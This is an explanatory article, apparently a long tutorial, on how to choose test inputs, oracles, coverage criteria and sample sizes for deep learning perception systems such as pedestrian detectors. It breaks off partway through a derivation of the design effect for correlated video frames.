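# Choosing test inputs for deep learning systems that perceive the physical world

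## How test inputs are chosen for ordinary software, and what a camera changes

Software testing is the practice of running a program on chosen inputs and checking whether it behaves correctly. Only the smallest programs have few enough possible inputs to try them all, so testers usually have to choose, and the value of a passed test depends on that choice. Software engineers have good methods for choosing, which rely on facts about ordinary programs that are usually taken for granted: a document or comment states what the program should accept, the program rejects everything else, and a serious error often crashes it.

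A tester has much less to guide the choice of inputs for a deep learning system. The system's behaviour comes from a neural network, which is a long chain of arithmetic. A training procedure adjusts the constants in that arithmetic, often millions of them, to fit example data, so no programmer writes down its rules. When the network reads a camera, a microphone or a lidar, which measures distances with laser light, its inputs come from places such as streets and hospital wards, and nobody can list them all. Yoo explains in the lecture slides *Test Adequacy & Input Generation for DNNs* that for traditional software a tester can sample inputs at random, search for them or synthesise them, but for a deep learning system that faces the physical world, somebody has to go out and collect them. Yoo says random sampling and search are still possible, but questions whether they would be relevant.

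The *system under test* is the trained network, or the machine that contains it. A *test input* is one item the tester feeds to it, which may be an image, a sensor recording or a whole driving scene. An *oracle* is whatever the tester uses to determine the correct output for that input.

### A square-root routine and a file parser

*Introduction to Software Testing*, a chapter of the online textbook *The Fuzzing Book*, works through a square-root routine a few lines long. The routine uses the Newton–Raphson method to find the square root of x. It starts with the guess x/2 and replaces each guess g with (g + x/g)/2 until the guess stops changing.

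A tester begins with the *precondition*, which states what inputs the routine must handle. Here it is any number from zero up. The input −1 sends the routine into an endless loop, but that is the fault of whoever called it with −1, or of the surrounding program, which should have checked. The tester then sorts the valid inputs into *equivalence classes*, groups whose members the program should treat alike, so that testing one or two members of each is enough. A reasonable division would be zero, fractions below one, perfect squares, and other numbers above one. The tester also tests *boundary values*, the inputs at the edges of the groups, because programmers make mistakes there most often.

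The oracle uses mathematics to check the routine's answer by squaring it and comparing the result with x. Squaring the routine's answer for 2 gives 1.9999999999999996, so the comparison needs a small tolerance. Because this check is so quick, random testing takes very little time. The Fuzzing Book runs 10,000 random values between one and about a million in roughly 15 milliseconds, and every one passes.

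The routine still fails when the input is zero, because it then divides by zero. The random tests drew from a range that started at one, but including zero would hardly have helped. The chance of drawing exactly zero is one in a million according to the book. However, Python's random generator picks among 2^53 fractions, so the true figure is nearer one in 10^16. A boundary-value test finds the fault at once. It also finds a fault in the book's repaired version, which treats zero as a special case. The smallest positive number a 64-bit float can hold, about 5 × 10^−324, rounds to zero when halved, so the routine divides by zero again.

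A file parser reads files in a format such as JPEG, and a published standard defines which byte sequences are legal. Testers test parsers by *fuzzing*, which in its simplest form means feeding a program random bytes and seeing whether it crashes or hangs. University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025) traces the idea to a stormy night in 1988, when noise on a telephone line added garbage characters to the commands one of its authors was typing and crashed the programs receiving them. Students then deliberately fed random input to UNIX utilities and crashed between 25% and 33% of those they tried.

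Random bytes work here because a crash can serve as the oracle, so testers can recognize a failure without knowing the correct output. A program that accepts files from untrusted sources should not crash on any file. This oracle is crude, and in the Wisconsin textbook's example, a Java compiler that printed the Gettysburg Address in Latin would pass. But crashes are almost never false alarms. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) reports that Google's OSS-Fuzz service has found tens of thousands of bugs since 2016 with a false positive rate near zero. Invalid inputs don't distort the results either, because a sound parser rejects them with an error message, and each one wastes only a fraction of a second.

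Few purely random inputs get past a parser's first checks, so many modern fuzzers record which parts of the code each input reaches. *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014), a blog post, describes running a fuzzer called afl on a JPEG decoder, starting from a text file containing the word "hello". The decoder rejected the file. When afl happened to change the first byte to the value that opens every JPEG, the decoder still rejected the file, but by a slightly different path through its code, so afl kept the change and built on it. With no information about the format, afl got past the decoder's checks one at a time. After about six hours on an eight-core machine, it had produced a legal JPEG, a blank grey picture 3 pixels wide and 784 tall.

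### The same methods on an image classifier

Suppose we then give that blank picture to an image classifier, a network that assigns each image one label from a fixed list, in this case of animals. The classifier will accept the picture once it is resized, and will label it as an animal.

The network accepts any *tensor*, or grid of numbers, that has the right shape. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, contrast this with a square-root function. That function should raise an exception when it receives a negative number, whereas an animal classifier that receives a photograph of a car returns the name of an animal without raising an exception. The usual classifier always picks one of its listed classes because its last step turns scores into probabilities that add up to one across them, and the list doesn't include "none of these"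 unless a designer adds it.

A neural network runs the same multiplications for every image and doesn't crash when it gives a wrong label, so crashes can no longer serve as the oracle. Riccio, Jahangirova and colleagues (2020) note in *Testing machine learning based systems*, a review of 70 papers, that without an oracle, tests can detect only crashes. The method that produced a JPEG from "hello" doesn't work either, because it relies on recording which branches each input takes. A network's code is a short sequence of library calls, all of which a single input can exercise. Its decisions are encoded in the trained constants, which have no branches for a fuzzer to record.

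Preconditions and equivalence classes need a specification, which deep learning systems usually lack. In *Deep Learning & Software Engineering*, a workshop report for the US National Science Foundation, Devanbu, Dwyer and colleagues (2020) observe that teams generally turn to deep learning because the problem is too complex to specify analytically. In *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers*, Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2020) describe the system's intended behavior as implicit in the training data. For a pedestrian detector, the natural equivalence classes are images with a pedestrian and images without, but sorting images into those classes is the task the detector was built to do. Boundary values are also hard to choose. A tester can enter zero to test the edge of the square root function's domain, but has no similar way to specify an image on the boundary between "pedestrian"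 and "no pedestrian".

Engineers can still write partial specifications. *RBT4DNN* (2025) starts from requirements in structured natural language, each with a precondition and a postcondition, for example "if a vehicle is close ahead, do not accelerate." The method then trains a text-guided image generator to produce images that satisfy the precondition, and any image on which the network violates the postcondition counts as a fault. Each precondition picks out a subset of inputs that is close to an equivalence class, but it does not define what counts as an input in the first place.

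None of this applies to the ordinary code around the network, such as the image decoder, memory management and file-format handling. That code can crash, and fuzzing still works just as well on it.

### How many images there are

The standard small example in this field is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits stored as greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. Each of the 784 pixels takes one of 256 values, so the number of possible images is

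256^784 = 10^(784 × log₁₀ 256) ≈ 10^1888.

A colour camera frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels has three values per pixel, or 6,220,800 in all. Each value can take 256 levels, so there are 256^6,220,800 possible frames, or about 10^14,981,000. For one second of video at 30 frames per second, the exponent is thirty times larger.

A function that takes the square root of a single-precision number has far fewer possible inputs. Excluding infinities and the codes for "not a number", the format has 2^32 − 2^24 values, or about 4.3 billion. That is few enough that Gladman, Innocente and colleagues (2025) could test them all. In *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Double Extended, and Quadruple Precision*, they report that every library they tested rounded the square root correctly for every input.

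The digit classifier is hard to test with random inputs partly because most of its possible inputs have no correct answer. Size alone doesn't explain the difficulty, since a parser that reads a one-kilobyte file has 256^1024, about 10^2466, possible inputs, far more than the classifier, and fuzzers find bugs in parsers every day. A kilobyte of random bytes is a fair test of a parser, which should reject the input and carry on. A random grid of 784 grey values looks like television static, and no digit from zero to nine is a correct label for it. Devanbu and colleagues write more generally that fuzzing assumes a program well defined over most of its input domain. Byun and colleagues put the chance of drawing a realistic image at random close to zero.

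### The semantic manifold problem

The name for this difficulty comes from Yoo (2019). As Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020) describe it in *SINVAD*, only a minuscule fraction of all possible images is meaningful, and nobody can say clearly which regions of the image space make up that fraction.

In geometry, a *manifold* is a shape that looks flat from close up, as the Earth's surface does. That surface sits in three-dimensional space, but latitude and longitude are enough to fix any point on it. Researchers suppose that natural images are similar. An image of a handwritten seven has 784 pixel values, but a few features, such as slant, thickness, size and the length of the bar, account for most of the differences between sevens. If so, images of sevens and other digits lie on or near a surface of few dimensions inside a 784-dimensional space. The *semantic manifold* is the part of that space that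 is meaningful for the task, and almost any step in a random direction leads off it.

If testers could write down where the manifold ends, they could use that as a precondition and return to the methods used for ordinary software. This is difficult partly because a rule separating pictures of digits from everything else would have to define what makes a digit a digit, and people train networks because they cannot write such rules.

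The boundary of the set of valid inputs is also blurred. In one example that Yoo's slides reproduce, a program bends the strokes of a handwritten 5 a little at a time until the upper part closes into a circle and the result could pass for a 9. There is no single step at which it stops being a 5. Riccio and colleagues therefore call the set of valid inputs ambiguous. A classifier's confidence is also not a reliable sign that an input is valid. Kang and colleagues note that it is fairly easy to construct an image that resembles noise but that a network classifies with high confidence as a cheetah.

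The evidence so far is discouraging for using a numerical image-quality score to decide whether altered images are still recognizable. *TestifAI* (2026) used a standard measure of how far a set of altered images has drifted from the originals, and found that images a person could identify and images nobody could identify could have the same score. The right cut-off depended on the data set, the kind of alteration and the application, so someone who knew the domain had to choose it. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that checking images by hand is still common.

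### Valid, realistic, relevant, label-preserving

Testers may want a "good" test image to be valid, realistic, relevant or label-preserving, and these terms are easily confused. Riccio and Tonella define a *valid* input as one to which a person who knows the domain can confidently assign a label from that domain. A *realistic* input resembles, by eye or by measurement, one that a real sensor would record. Riccio and Tonella point out that an input can be valid without being realistic, since a digitally altered dog can look absurd and still be recognisable as an animal. A *relevant* input could reach the system in its intended use, and is common or dangerous enough to matter. *Label preservation* applies only to inputs made by changing an existing input, called the *seed*, and holds when the changed input has the same correct answer as its seed.

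For example, a network might read speed-limit signs for a bus in Singapore. The seed is an ordinary photograph of a sign showing 50, and each of four changes to the photograph removes just one of the properties.

| Change to the photograph | Valid | Realistic | Relevant | Label preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexpose it, as low sun would, until the number disappears | no | yes | yes | yes |
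| Redraw it in flat colours, like an old video game | yes | no | yes, as a scene | yes |
| Add convincing falling snow | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Retouch the 5 into an 8 | yes | yes | yes | no |

The last row is the most likely to mislead a tester in practice, because the picture is flawless but a tester who still expects the answer 50 will mark a correct system wrong. The snow is irrelevant only because of where the bus runs. For a bus in Oslo, it would be one of the first things to test. Relevance is therefore undefined until someone states the conditions of use, which engineers call the operational design domain. The redrawn sign is only partly relevant, since the bus will meet that sign on that road but its camera will never record those exact pixels. All testing in simulators relies on this distinction.

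The overexposed photograph is a difficult case for the definition. It is invalid because no person can read it, but low sun does this to real cameras, and the bus still has to respond sensibly. It is reasonable to discard invalid inputs when testing a classifier in a laboratory, but discarding all of them when testing a machine on a road would remove some of the inputs that matter most.

### The oracle problem and the metamorphic workaround

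Even a good image is useless as a test until somebody knows the right answer. The difficulty of getting that answer is the *oracle problem*, and it is much older than deep learning. A 2015 survey by Earl Barr, Mark Harman and colleagues, which the talk slides *SBST in the Age of AI Systems* quote at length, measures oracles against an ideal one, the ground truth G, that always gives the right verdict. A practical oracle D is *sound* if every behaviour a that it passes really is correct, and *complete* if it passes every correct behaviour:

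sound: D(a) ⇒ G(a)  complete: G(a) ⇒ D(a)

The crash oracle is complete, since a correct program does not crash, but it is far from sound, as the example of the Latin Gettysburg Address shows. It is still complete when applied to an image classifier, but it is useless there because it passes everything.

Yoo writes that human labelling is often the only effective oracle for systems that take in raw photographs, video or speech, and that it is extremely expensive. The expense of finding each failure grows as the system improves. If a classifier errs once in a thousand images, a tester who labels randomly chosen images must label about a thousand to find one failure.

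*Metamorphic testing* avoids some of that labour. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then compares the outputs from before and after the change. Yoo's example is the sine function. Since sin(π − x) = sin(x), a program that gives different results for x and π − x has a fault, which the tester can detect without knowing the correct value of either. For an image classifier M, an original image i and a harmless change f, the relation becomes M(f(i)) = M(i). A handwritten 5 with noise on a few of its pixels should still be classified as a 5, and the steering for a road should stay the same when only the weather in the picture changes, provided the weather would not alter how a careful driver steers.

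Even for the sine, the method can miss errors that are consistent across inputs. A program that returned 0.3 for every input would satisfy the relation, just as a classifier that calls every 5 a 3 stays consistent under noise. The method is weaker still for images, because the relation for the sine is a theorem, while the relation for images assumes that people would give the changed image the same label. Riccio and Tonella found in a study with 220 human assessors that generators of test images do not always preserve the label. For small changes, it is worth replacing the question "what is this?" with the easier question "is this still the same thing?", but this keeps the tests close to the seeds, so they miss mistakes that occur only on images unlike any seed.

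### How far ordinary software escapes

Much of the contrast so far is one of degree, because ordinary software can also be hard to test. Random text seldom gets past a compiler's syntax check, so the tester has to generate legal programs, and the worst compiler bugs produce wrong code without any crash. Fuzzers also struggle to find some inputs. *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* acknowledges that afl may be completely unable to get past a check that compares a whole password at once, since the fuzzer gets no signal when a guess is partly right.

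Numerical code becomes hard to test exhaustively once the input exceeds 32 bits. Gladman and colleagues could not try every case with academic resources for double-precision functions, or for single-precision functions of two arguments, which have up to 2^64 pairs of inputs. They searched for the worst errors instead, so they can report only a lower bound on the largest error. In single precision, several libraries' Bessel and log-gamma functions were off by millions of units in the last place, where a unit is the gap between neighbouring representable numbers.

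Control software also takes input from the physical world. A hand-written anti-lock braking program reads wheel-speed sensors on roads that nobody can list in advance, and its input is a history of readings over time, which multiplies the possibilities. Camera images can cause problems even for software that doesn't use a neural network. For example, an old-fashioned lane finder that looks for bright stripes will report lanes in a picture of a zebra.

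Still, the braking program takes only a handful of inputs, each with a name and a unit. An engineer can specify that a wheel speed of −400 km/h is invalid, and the program can check for it. A camera delivers six million numbers at a time, and none of them means anything on its own, so range checks on individual pixels can't distinguish a street from static. The learned network adds a second difficulty because it has no readable rules to show a tester where the program's output changes. Together, the camera and the network leave conventional methods with little basis for choosing test inputs.

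### Sampling, synthesis and search

Yoo's three options for ordinary software still apply in altered form, and testers often combine them. Random sampling now draws from recordings of the real world instead of from all possible pixel values, so the inputs are realistic, but rare events are as rare in them as in the world. Synthesis means making an input by editing an existing image, arranging objects in a simulator or using a generative model. A generative model is a network that turns a short list of numbers into a full image resembling its training data, and its *latent space* is the set of all such lists. Nearby lists tend to produce similar images, so a small change to a list usually gives a slightly different digit or street, whereas a random change to the pixels would give noise. Search means scoring inputs by how close they bring the system to failure, altering the most promising ones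 and repeating. SINVAD, Kang and colleagues' tool, searches a latent space. When they ran a similar search over raw pixels for comparison, it produced something like static.

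## Describing the conditions a test set must represent

Before sampling, synthesising or searching for test inputs, a tester has to decide which kinds of situation the inputs should include. An engineer can list the conditions in which a car will drive, such as rain, darkness and the car's own speed, but not every image its camera might capture. The list of conditions partly replaces the missing precondition. It sorts inputs into groups, much as the equivalence classes did for the square-root routine, and the tester can then make sure every group contains a test.

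### An operational design domain for a pedestrian detector

A developer might build a network to find pedestrians in images from a car's front camera. To define the operational design domain (ODD), the developer might state that the car will drive in towns and on country roads at up to 70 km/h, by day and by night, in rain but not in snow. Each part gives a factor and the values it may take. Snow is outside this ODD, so the network need not find pedestrians in a snowstorm, but the car must detect that it has left the ODD.

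The International Organization for Standardization publishes a vocabulary for such statements, ISO 34503, which groups the conditions under three headings (ISO, 2023). Scenery includes the type of road, its surface, signs and junctions. Environmental conditions include wind, rain, snow, airborne particles, illumination and radio connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. No heading covers clothing or how much of a person a parked van hides. Both affect how a person appears on camera, so anyone testing a pedestrian detector has to add them.

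One possible list has ten factors with four values each:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Road | town street, junction, country road, car park |
| Rain | none, light, moderate, heavy |
| Fog | none, thin, moderate, dense |
| Light | daylight, dusk, night with street lamps, night without |
| Glare from sun or headlamps | none, from the side, from ahead, from several directions |
| Share of the person hidden | none, a quarter, half, three quarters |
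| Clothing | dark, light, patterned, high-visibility |
| Pedestrian | adult, child, wheelchair user, person pushing a bicycle |
| Movement | standing, walking across, walking along the road, running |
| Speed of the car | 15, 30, 50, 70 km/h |

Together these give 4^10 = 1,048,576 combinations. Staging each one for one minute would take two years without a break. Some combinations make no sense and can be excluded. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) defines a test suite as containing only combinations that satisfy stated constraints. Excluding combinations helps little here, because removing car parks at 50 and 70 km/h still leaves 917,504.

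### What the standards require

Under ISO 34503, developers must check how much of the operational design domain (ODD) their test scenarios cover. ISO also calls for tests outside the ODD, to make sure that nobody can misuse the system in conditions it was not designed for.

ISO 21448 concerns the *safety of the intended functionality*, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that does what its makers built it to do, but not well enough. In the example in ISO (2022), an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes, although no part of it has failed. The circumstance that led to the mistake is called a *triggering condition*, and each row of the table above is a guess at where such conditions may lie.

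ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It tells testers to derive test cases with an appropriate mix of familiar methods, including equivalence classes and boundary values. Engineers could not apply these methods to pixels, but they can apply them to conditions. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies the document to a network that detects traffic signs. Hawkins writes the ODD in the ISO 34503 format and picks out six factors: rain, fog and glare with four values each, and ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign with three each. That makes 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations, and the example requires data for every viable one.

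Even this short list leaves few photographs for each combination of conditions. The example starts from about 52,000 photographs of 43 classes of sign, or roughly 30 per combination. If every class had to appear in every combination, there would be more cases to cover than photographs. Too few of the photographs show heavy rain, so the developers add synthetic images.

All three documents are first editions, and two are under review. ISO began studying a working draft of the next ISO 21448 on 3 July 2026 and has marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision. Work on a technical report of worked examples began in June 2026, according to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*.

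### Covering every pair and every triple

Testers of ordinary software often face more combinations of factors than they can run, so they usually test only the combinations within small groups of factors. They assume that most failures require only two or three conditions at once, such as dark clothing on an unlit road, regardless of the other factors. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) describes a *covering array* of strength t as a minimal list of tests in which every combination of values of any t factors appears at least once.

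Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair of factors has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, which makes 720 in all. A single test contains 45 of them, one for each pair of factors, so no list shorter than 16 tests can contain them all. In fact 16 tests are enough for at most five four-valued factors, but a simple construction handles ten with 28:

1. Number the values of each factor from 0 to 3. Split the ten factors into two groups of five, and give each factor a partner in the other group.
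2. Take a classical design of 16 tests that contains every pair of values for five factors. Use it for the first group, and set every partner to the same number as its factor. These tests contain every pair except those in which a factor and its own partner differ.
3. Add tests in which the whole first group takes one number and the whole second group takes another. There are 4 × 3 = 12 ways to choose the two numbers, and these 12 tests supply the missing pairs.

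A similar doubling gives every triple in 112 tests.

| What the tests must contain | How many there are | Tests that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Every single value | 40 | 4 |
| Every pair | 720 | 28 |
| Every triple | 7,680 | 112 |
| Every full combination | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

A pairwise set will probably miss a failure that occurs only when dark clothing, an unlit road and heavy rain coincide, because any three factors have 64 combinations of values and 28 tests can contain at most 28 of them. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) shows a detector that was sensitive to combinations of factors. The detector found both a blue car and a pedestrian in blue trousers. When both colours changed to white, it found the pedestrian but missed the car. When the colours stayed white but the type of car changed, it found the car but missed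 the pedestrian, so the white trousers alone did not cause the miss. Testers typically use covering arrays alongside random tests because pairwise sets can miss such combinations.

Testers can also score a set of images they already have, and *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, for example, uses combinatorial testing to find out where data are missing. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for simulated driving tests, computes for each factor d the share of its values that appear in the test set, Cov_d, and likewise the share of pairs, Cov_pair. It then combines them:

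Cov = α Σ w_d Cov_d + (1 − α) Cov_pair

The weights w_d add up to one, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much individual values count relative to pairs. Four well-chosen tests from the pedestrian table would include every individual value but only 180 of the 720 pairs. With α at one half, they would score 62.5%, which makes the four tests seem much more thorough than they are.

### Many images behind one description

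Each test in a covering array is only a description, and countless images can fit it. Images of an "adult in dark clothing, half hidden, crossing an unlit country road in light rain" can show different faces, postures, hedges and puddles, and a detector that succeeds on one may fail on another. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* proposes a sample size for each cell, in addition to two- or three-way coverage and tests at the boundaries of continuous factors. At a hundred images per test, the pedestrian detector would need 2,800 images for the pairwise set, 11,200 for the three-way set and 105 million for the full table.

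A single value can also cover a wide range of conditions. "Heavy rain" is a range, and a tester short of time may try only the heaviest, assuming that a detector that handles it will also handle lighter rain. *M$^3$-Test* (2026) gives reason to doubt this. It disturbed the inputs of models that answer questions about pictures, for example by blurring the picture and adding typing errors to the question. Combinations at maximum strength missed failures that appeared at nearby, milder settings. The average failure rate was also misleading. A model could fail fewer than 1% of the combined tests, even though a quarter of the requests that had passed every single-disturbance test failed under at least one combination. About 90% of the failures recurred when the tests were repeated, though the models tested were not road-perception systems.

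Hawkins's example includes a check on intermediate levels. Testers add artificial haze to the images in increasing amounts and look for the point where the sign detector falls below its required score. The chosen network met the requirement up to a haze setting of 0.5. This method tests one factor at a time and works only for factors that a program can increase gradually.

Somebody also has to tag each image with the conditions it shows, and an image wrongly tagged "light clothing" is counted in the wrong cell. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) presents a method that looks for weaknesses along factors people name in advance, and the method has to allow for errors in those tags.

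### Conditions nobody listed

The pedestrian table has no row for the type or colour of a nearby car, although in the 2019 example these determined whether the detector found the pedestrian. The tester can add these attributes only after learning that they matter. ISO concedes in ISO 34503 that in practice no ODD will cover everything that can occur where a vehicle operates.

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they make the system behave hazardously. It labels the unknown hazardous scenarios Area 3.

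| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: the detector reliably finds adults in daylight | Area 2: it often misses people in dark clothing on unlit roads |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: it would cope with a carnival costume, but nobody has tried one | Area 3: it would miss a person carrying a large mirror, and nobody has thought of that |

Developers try to shrink Areas 2 and 3. When they discover a hazardous scenario, it moves from Area 3 to Area 2. They can then fix the detector, which makes the scenario harmless, or restrict where the car may drive, which puts it outside the ODD. A covering array can partly help with Area 3, because it makes testers try combinations they would not have picked, some of which may be hazardous. But it can't produce the mirror, so a set with 100% coverage of the ten factors may leave that part of Area 3 as large as before.

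ISO therefore has developers evaluate known and unknown scenarios separately. Its list of safety measures includes long-term vehicle testing and monitoring of incidents after release. Both can reveal road conditions that the engineers left out.

### Learning the factors from data

A program can also derive the factors from the images, so that nobody has to list them. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, define *manifold combination coverage* for this purpose. They train a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks of which one, the encoder, compresses an image into d numbers and the other, the decoder, rebuilds the image from them. Each of the d numbers serves as a factor. They cut its range into k intervals that contain equal shares of the training images, which divides the latent space into k^d cells. The coverage of a test set A is then

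coverage(A) = (number of different cells that the images in A fall into) / k^d

In their illustration with handwritten digits, d is 2 and k is 10, so there are 100 cells. They left every 2 and every 6 out of a small test set, which filled 34 of the cells. When they ran points from some of the empty cells through the decoder, it produced 2s and 6s. Another empty cell, close to the zeros in the test set, produced a zero in a different style. A tester can therefore see pictures of what is missing without naming any condition in advance. The measure also doesn't depend on the network under test, whereas neuron coverage, which counts the internal units that the tests activate, changes each time engineers retrain the network.

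The number of cells soon becomes a problem again, because the method counts full combinations rather than pairs. Byun and colleagues divided each of seven latent numbers into five or six intervals, which gives 78,125 or 279,936 cells. Their largest suites had 10,000 images, so they could fill at most 13% of the smaller grid.

The learned factors may also mean nothing to a person. Training rewards the autoencoder for reconstructing images and for spreading their codes in a round, bell-shaped cloud. Neither goal ties one number to rain and another to clothing, so a single number may mix both. Because the cloud is round, it has no natural axes, and choosing different ones would divide the same images into different cells and change the score. A developer who has filled cell (3, 1, 5, 2, 2, 4, 1) can't tell a regulator whether the tests included children at night. The encoder also can't be relied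 on to represent a condition absent from its training images, such as the person with the mirror. It will even assign an image of television static to some cell, and that image will count as coverage.

### Whether coverage finds more failures than chance

Byun and colleagues compared test suites selected for coverage with random suites of equal size, drawn from the same pools of images, on nine networks. For handwritten digits, 7 to 8% of the images selected for coverage revealed a failure, against 11 to 12% of the random ones. For small colour photographs of objects, both rates were about 11% on two of the three networks. (The random figure for the third appears as 1.1%, probably a misprint.) For steering a car from camera images, the rates were 31 to 65% for coverage and 16 to 17% for random selection. The steering images came from different circumstances than the training data, and a method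 that rewards variety has more to gain in that case. But selecting the images on which the steering network was least certain revealed even more failures, at 56 to 78%. All nine networks had fewer than a million trained parameters, so the figures may not carry over to larger ones.

There is less evidence for conditions that people describe. In *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, Proma and Alexander remark that few empirical studies have examined whether explicitly covering situations is useful. NIST, the US standards institute, lists a combinatorial-testing study on driver assistance. In that study, covering interactions greatly reduced the number of tests without lowering the share of planted faults they revealed, but planted faults are a poor stand-in for a trained network's own mistakes.

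Direct comparisons from 2025 or 2026 that measure perception failures are hard to find. The closest is *FATE-VLA* (2026), which tested networks that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. It compared random tests with tests chosen to differ from one another as much as possible. Over 200 tests, the two methods' failure rates differed by only 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points, excluding one network that failed so often that any method would find failures. Choosing varied tests has a similar aim to covering a list of conditions, though the two are not the same.

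Picking values at random from the pedestrian table is hard to beat because it already covers most pairs. In 28 random tests, each pair of values has a 1 − (15/16)^28, or about 84%, chance of appearing. The covering array raises that to 100%, which is worth having but unlikely to change the number of failures much. Picking at random from road recordings can easily miss rare combinations. If heavy rain appears in 1% of frames and unlit roads in 5%, and the two are independent, only one frame in 2,000 shows both. A tester with a list of conditions knows to look for such frames.

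The list doesn't specify how much that frame should count. In a covering array, the case of a wheelchair user in dense fog counts as much as that of an adult in daylight. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that the branching diagrams the car industry uses to organise test conditions are too restrictive for an ODD, and that a probability model should be used instead. Such a model needs figures for how often each condition occurs, which have to be measured on the road.

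## Drawing test inputs at random from the real world

A recording of real driving provides both the frequencies such a model needs and the test inputs. If a car's camera runs for a year and a tester picks moments from the recording at random, heavy rain appears in the sample about as often as the car encountered it. The sample can also include things nobody thought to list, such as the person carrying a large mirror.

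### What makes a recording realistic

Real recordings are realistic by definition, but edited photographs, simulated scenes and generated images need evidence that they resemble real recordings closely enough. A recording can still be invalid, like the one of the overexposed speed-limit sign, and it is relevant only if it comes from the kind of driving the system will do.

The guarantee covers only the sensor that made the recording. If a manufacturer moves or upgrades the camera, the old recordings only approximate what it would now capture. Recordings also don't respond to the decisions of the system under test. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, distinguishes processing a recording from carrying out a new drive. In a new drive, braking changes what the camera sees a moment later. If the system would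 have braked three seconds into a recording, every later frame shows the street from a place where the car would not be.

Recordings therefore suit tests of a single network, such as a pedestrian detector, better than tests of a whole car. A simulator, or a driving world model (a network that generates video to match the car's actions), can fill in the missing frames, but testers then have to show that those frames are realistic.

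### How many clean tests a claim needs

Suppose the pedestrian detector fails on a share p of the inputs it will meet in use, and a tester draws n of those inputs independently. Each one passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. To claim after a clean run that the failure rate is below p, the tester needs a run so long that a detector as bad as p would seldom get through it. The usual meaning of "seldom" is 5% of the time:

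(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The numerator is about −3, and for small p the denominator is close to −p, so n is about 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the exact formula gives 29,956 tests and the rule gives 30,000.

The formula doesn't include the number of possible images or anything about the network, so a tester can put an upper limit on the failure rate without considering either. No other way of choosing inputs does this with so little effort. The 95% confidence means that a detector failing on 1 input in 10,000 would pass the test one time in twenty. The probability that this particular detector is good enough may not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely the detector was to be good before the test.

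Even a good detector may not get through the tests without a failure. One that fails once in 20,000 inputs, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing all 29,956. To have a 90% chance, it would have to fail only about once in 284,000. The tester can allow one failure, but then needs about 47,400 tests, or 63,000 to allow two. The tester has to decide this before testing, because anyone who starts again with new inputs after every failure will eventually get a sample with no failures, even from a poor detector.

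### Road deaths and 275 million miles

The best-known use of this formula is for whole cars, counting each mile as a test and a death as a failure. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the US research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, their benchmark was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for American drivers at the time. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

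Even that would show only that the cars were no worse than people. Measuring their death rate to within 20% takes far more driving. At 95% confidence, the random error in a count of k deaths is about 1.96/√k of the count, so an error of 20% requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. In 2016, no developer had driven more than about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

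Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has since driven 271 million miles without a human driver, as Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. That is 4 million short of the RAND figure, but reaching it would not settle how Waymo compares with the benchmark. Somebody has to decide whether a death counts when another driver runs into a stationary robotaxi. The benchmark also covers all American roads, while Waymo operates in 15 cities, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Finally, the formula assumes a single system with a fixed failure rate, but different versions of the software drove different parts of the 271 million miles.

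### When 30,000 frames are worth 111

The formula also assumes that tests are independent, but consecutive video frames are not. If the detector misses a pedestrian in one frame, it will probably miss the same pedestrian a thirtieth of a second later. A test set of 30,000 frames from 100 ten-second clips covers only 100 stretches of road.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*. Let each clip have m frames, let each frame's result (0 for a pass, 1 for a failure) have variance σ², and let r be the correlation between the results of any two frames in the same clip. The variance of the number of failures in a clip has a term for each frame and a term for each ordered pair of frames:

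mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)r]

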